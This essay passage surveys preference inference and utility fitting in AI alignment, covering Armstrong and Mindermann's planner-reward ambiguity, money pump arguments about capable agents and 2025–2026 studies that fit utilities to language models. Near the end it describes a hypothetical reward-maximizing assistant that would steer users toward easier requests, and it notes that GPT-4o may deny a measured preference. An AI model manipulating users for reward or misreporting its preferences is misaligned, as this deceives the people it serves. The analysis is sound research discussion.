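Whichever way the waiter asks, he could fit a utility function to the woman's answers. How much he could learn from it depends on what it ranks. If it ranks complete histories, some utility function fits anything she does. Suppose she orders tea, coffee and tea on three mornings. There are eight possible histories of three orders, and her choices maximize utility if we assign 1 to her history and 0 to the other seven. If chance events such as the weather affect what she does, we can assign 1 to every history in which she acts at each point as she actually would, and 0 to the rest. Her behavior then has an expected utility of 1, the highest possible.

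*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. She may prefer apples to oranges, but a function that gives 1 only to this exact sequence of purchases fits just as well. Such functions are useless for prediction. If a woman drinks tea, coffee and tea on three mornings, a function that gives 1 only to "tea, coffee, tea, tea" and one that gives 1 only to "tea, coffee, tea, coffee" both fit her choices so far, but they imply different drinks on the fourth morning.

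Afriat's theorem rules out the tea and coffee shopper's purchases only because it describes bundles by the quantity of each good and assumes that more is better. A fitted utility function is therefore informative only if someone has already limited what it may rank.

### Loving tea, hating tea, or neither

Suppose we rank only drinks, and the woman always picks tea over coffee. The natural conclusion that she likes tea better assumes that she is trying to get what she likes, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation. The observer sees only the policy, and at least three pairs of planner and reward function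 produce the woman's policy.

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | She orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the drink with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Picks the drink with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Tea |
| Picks tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Tea |

The planner in the last row works with any rewards, so every reward function fits every policy. Watching her for longer would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation.

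Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same evidence by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Suppose the program for the simplest pair that fits the woman's conduct has 10,000 lines. A few more lines can compute her policy by applying the planner to the reward. A few more can turn that policy into a pair like those in the table, for example by giving a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else. If these steps add 20 lines, the new pair needs at most 10,020, so it is almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits.

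The pair that people would ordinarily accept is probably longer. Suppose the woman orders coffee whenever the menu prints it in large type. We might say that she likes tea but is easily distracted. The simple pair gives coffee a reward of 1 on those days and never counts an order as a mistake. A realistic pair has to specify how strong each of her biases is, and this takes a great deal of information. Armstrong and Mindermann mention the experiments with social security numbers, and ask why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They offer this part of the argument as a conjecture. But they prove that simplicity cannot distinguish a realistic pair from its opposite, because reversing the sign of every reward and making the planner seek the lowest one adds very little to the program. (The proof assumes a programming language that handles such steps briefly. One could invent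 a language in which the realistic pair takes a single character.)

The first two rows of the table may not describe different people. If a reward is only a number that the planner uses, multiplying it by −1 and seeking the lowest value is like changing the scale on a thermometer. Under Elliott's test, the two rows would describe the same psychology. They differ only if liking tea involves more than ordering it, such as enjoying the taste or being disappointed when the café runs out. In that case, the woman's smile when the tea arrives seems to be evidence for the first row. Armstrong and Mindermann could reply that her policy already includes her smiles, and that we still have to assume that smiles express liking.

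Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people must share some assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, since people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. They call these assumptions normative because they include views about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong's later method for synthesizing a person's preferences relies on such assumptions.

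Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that an observer should assume resource rationality, meaning that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. This could narrow the options considerably, because the observer could dismiss the planner that seeks the lowest reward, and could treat an order the woman made in a hurry as weaker evidence than one she thought about. The theorem still holds, since resource rationality is itself an assumption about how her mind works. A theorist who identifies preference with choice doesn't need this assumption, because on that view the woman cannot prefer coffee while always choosing tea. But that theorist also has to say that she prefers coffee whenever large type on the menu leads her to order it.

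### Must capable agents have utility functions?

Some writers on AI, including Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, have argued that a sufficiently capable system would behave as if it were maximizing expected utility, whatever its designers intended. Bales (2023) reconstructs the argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* as follows. An agent that violates the axioms of expected utility theory will accept a series of trades that leads to a certain loss. Capable systems will not be exploitable in this way, so they will satisfy the axioms.

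The argument's first step needs a separate money pump for each axiom, because the "coherence theorems" to which defenders often attribute that step do not establish it. The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker are not about trades or losses. Dutch book arguments are about sure losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs rather than her preferences. A money pump, in turn, works only if the agent chooses in the way the argument assumes.

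Completeness is a good test. The woman discussed earlier ranks neither an army career nor a church career above the other, even when the army offers another $500. Suppose she holds an offer of an army post at $40,500. She can swap it for a church post, and then swap the church post for the same army post at $40,000. She has no preference against either swap. If she makes both, she ends up with the same career and $500 less.

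The philosopher Johan Gustafsson gave a money pump argument for completeness in a 2022 book and then relied on completeness to defend the other axioms. But the woman's preferences do not force her to make both swaps. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report, Elliott Thornley pointed out in 2023 that she can protect herself by never accepting an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up the post at $40,500, she refuses the one at $40,000 and stays with the church. She has no preference between the church and the post at $40,000, so refusing does not go against her preferences.

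An agent who has transitive strict preferences and can foresee the trades can follow the rule without ever acting against a preference, even in a longer series of trades. Suppose she has given up A and must now choose between B and C. The rule forbids B because she likes it less than A, but she likes C even less than B. Since her strict preferences are transitive, she likes both B and C less than A, so with foresight she would never have given up A. Her ranking stays incomplete and no single utility function represents it, but nobody can pump money out of her. Her choices do depend on her history, so someone who sees her refuse the post at $40,000 cannot infer that she would refuse it if she had never held the better offer.

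Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds if we only want to predict how AI systems will behave, though he does not defend this. His main objection to the first step concerns continuity. Imagine someone who will pay a penny to avoid any chance of torture, however small. Her preferences violate continuity, but she gets a lower risk of torture for her penny, so she has not accepted a certain loss. Bales finds no argument in the literature that shows she would accept one.

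Bales also doubts that capable systems will avoid exploitation completely. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles like those of Guala's hiring committee, yet companies survive fierce competition. A flaw in an agent's preferences does no harm until somebody knows about it, wants to exploit it and has the right goods to trade. Satisfying the axioms also doesn't protect an agent from a rival who lies to it or threatens it. Satisfying them in every possible situation can require an impractical amount of computation, and designers could put their effort into other improvements. He concludes that exploitation is likely to push AI systems somewhat closer to maximizing expected utility, especially in situations they often face, but may not push them very close.

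Even if the conclusion were true, it would not be very informative, because any behaviour maximizes some expected utility. For the same reason, we cannot use a money pump to establish what an agent wants without already assuming some of it. The stamp collector who pays thirty cents to get her own stamp back maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly that series of trades. To say that she has lost something, we must already know that she cares about stamps and money, and does not care about trading for its own sake.

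A subjectivist can still use such arguments to give advice. The woman who ends up with the army post at $40,000 thinks it worse than the one she gave up, so we can criticize how she chose using only her own values. She can respond by completing her ranking or by keeping track of what she has turned down. The argument gives no reason to prefer either response, and it is no evidence that her ranking was complete all along.

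### Fitting utilities to language models

Researchers can ask a language model the same question many times without it remembering its earlier answers, so they can collect far more comparisons than a person would sit through. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid striking the Earth. They showed a model two at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and required the answer "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and reversed the order of the options, because models sometimes pick the same letter regardless of the outcome it stands for. They treat this habit as a sign of indifference because this improves the fit.

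A model's answers vary, so Mazeika and colleagues assume that the utility of each outcome x varies too, around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x with probability Φ(1), or about 84 per cent.

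Unlike the fit of a function over histories, this fit is nontrivial. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, but the fitted function has only 1,000 adjustable numbers, and Mazeika and colleagues tested it on comparisons they had not used to fit it. Its accuracy rose steadily with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25 per cent expected from tossing a coin for each pair. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

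The fitted functions also imply rates at which a model would trade one outcome for another. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices about saving different numbers of people that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They note that it may deny this preference if asked outright. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students also gave conflicting answers to different kinds of question, and nobody has shown that one kind reveals the real preferences. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the strongest models in the study, but much more capable models have since superseded both.

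### Changing the questions

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (June 2026) tested in *Incoherent Values?* whether such preferences hold up when the options change slightly. They took 100 outcomes from the earlier study's list and used an AI model to write seven versions of each, ordered from worst to best and differing in only one feature, such as how good a generator is. They had a second model check the order, then compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model should prefer version five to a given statement at least as often as it prefers version four to it. Ajayi and colleagues counted how often a model's preference for an outcome never fell from one version to the next better one.

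| Model | Never fell, reasoning off | Never fell, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |

The average over all 16 configurations was 59.5 per cent. But when the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one about 97 per cent of the time. So a model can reliably prefer version five to version four and still choose version four over some third statement more often than it chooses version five over that statement. Coherence did not increase steadily with model size. The full GPT-5.4 scored lower than Mini, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0 per cent. Reasoning before answering raised the GPT models' scores the most, but it lowered the score of GLM-4.5 Hybrid.

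These percentages are a rough guide to coherence. A single small dip in a model's preference is enough to fail it on all seven versions, even if its preference rises everywhere else. The models did well on a gentler measure, since knowing which version was on offer helped to predict their choices for about 95 per cent of the outcomes. The test can also be too easy. A model that rejected all seven versions every time would pass, because its preference would never fall. This may have helped Opus 4.6 with reasoning on, which had the highest score of any model even though its preference rose reliably across the versions in only 58 per cent of comparisons, against 86 per cent for Nano with reasoning off. Random wavering probably does not explain all the dips, since Ajayi and colleagues report that the models' individual answers were mostly decisive.

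### Offering models what they prefer

The other study from that month, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026), examined whether outcomes that a model ranks highly motivate it to do better work. It tested DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. Zhou and Ackerman first fitted utilities to each model's choices about saving people of various religions and countries, saving animals, and adopting policies. These utilities predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting.

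The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition and said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The entries came in pairs, one for an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and one for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged each pair without knowing which entry was which. The table below shows how often the entry for the top-third outcome won, leaving out ties.

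| Comparison | First entry won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do its best against no urging | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" against calling it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance, even with 8,400 pairs. Larger differences in utility did not help, and the models did no better work when they could save 1,000 people than when nothing was at stake. Urging the models on improved their results, so they were not already doing their best.

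Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences measured this way do not act as incentives. That seems right for these tasks, but it does not show that the models have no preferences about the outcomes. A translator who takes equal care over every contract may still prefer some clients to others. The models may also have treated the sponsor as fictional. Harmful outcomes did make their work worse, as we would expect if the models preferred that those outcomes not occur, but training to avoid helping with harm could also explain this. Zhou and Ackerman mention another 2026 study, by Katarina Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and their refusals, but had mixed effects or none on how well they did other tasks.

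OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 with stronger models, and Kimi K2.5 also has a successor. Because of the cost, Zhou and Ackerman did not test the strongest models available at the time. Current models may behave differently.

### Does a model that answers "A" prefer anything?

Someone who identifies preference with choice has to be careful about what these models chose. They chose letters, and no kayak or panda depended on their answers. Their answers reveal a disposition to answer in certain ways, which Guala, who allows that robots can have preferences, could count as a preference. But the writing experiment suggests that this disposition is narrower than a disposition to bring about the outcomes.

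Hausman restricts his account to human beings. If we extended it to language models, a preference would have to be a ranking that accounts for everything that influences the model's choices. The fitted utilities do not seem to be such a ranking. An instruction to try hard affected the models' work much more than having 1,000 lives at stake did, and no utility for outcomes explains why.

Jeffrey's theory suits the questions best, because they ask which of two pieces of news the model would rather have true. On this theory, a farmer can prefer rain without being able to do anything about it, so a ranking need not motivate anyone to write a better essay. The dips that Ajayi and colleagues found are a bigger problem for the theory, since a ranking of news should at least be transitive.

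If preference is a process of evaluation, we might expect a model's answers to be more consistent after it has reasoned. This was true of the GPT models but not of GLM-4.5 Hybrid. Someone who defines preference by ideal reflection would have to say whose reasoning counts as an improvement, and cannot just pick the setting with the higher score. Lichtenstein and Slovic would probably find the overall pattern familiar, since the answers to one kind of question are orderly but don't reliably predict the answers to another.

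### Designing AI without treating preferences as basic

Doubts like these lead Zhi-Xuan and colleagues to reject the assumptions behind much work on making AI systems safe and useful: that people approximately maximize a utility function, that rational agents maximize expected utility, and that a system should satisfy the preferences of its user, or the combined preferences of many people. They call this approach preferentist. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a system that learns only the preferences lacks the information it needs to extend them to new cases. For example, the coffee drinker has tea before important meetings, but a system that had recorded only her usual orders would bring her coffee on those mornings too.

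One proposal is to model a human decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by each of her values, then weighs those values against one another as far as she can, and then acts on the resulting ranking. The second stage may leave gaps in the ranking. Someone choosing between staying in a democracy, where she risks severe poverty, and moving to a secure country without political freedom may find the options neither better, worse nor equal. A system that assigned a number to each would rank them anyway, and might steer her towards one before she had formed a preference.

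For the same reason, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not want every AI system to have a complete ranking. Suppose an assistant earns a reward of 10 for each easy request it completes and 2 for each hard one, and maximizes the total. It would gain by persuading its users to make easier requests. They suggest that the assistant should rank outcomes only within a fixed series of requests, not across different series. It would still prefer a good answer to a bad one, but it would not prefer to receive different requests. This proposal deliberately uses the incompleteness that the money pump was supposed to rule out. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build such incomplete preferences into large systems.

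In their view, an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and the people it affects should agree on those standards. Their account of preference doesn't require this, since a designer could accept that people construct their preferences and still want a system to satisfy those preferences. The account also leaves open what an evaluation is. If the woman in the café prefers tea because she values calm, something must make it true that she values calm, and the obvious candidates are again her choices, judgements and dispositions. But a designer who knows that she values calm can predict that she will want something other than tea if the café's tea turns out to be the stronger drink.
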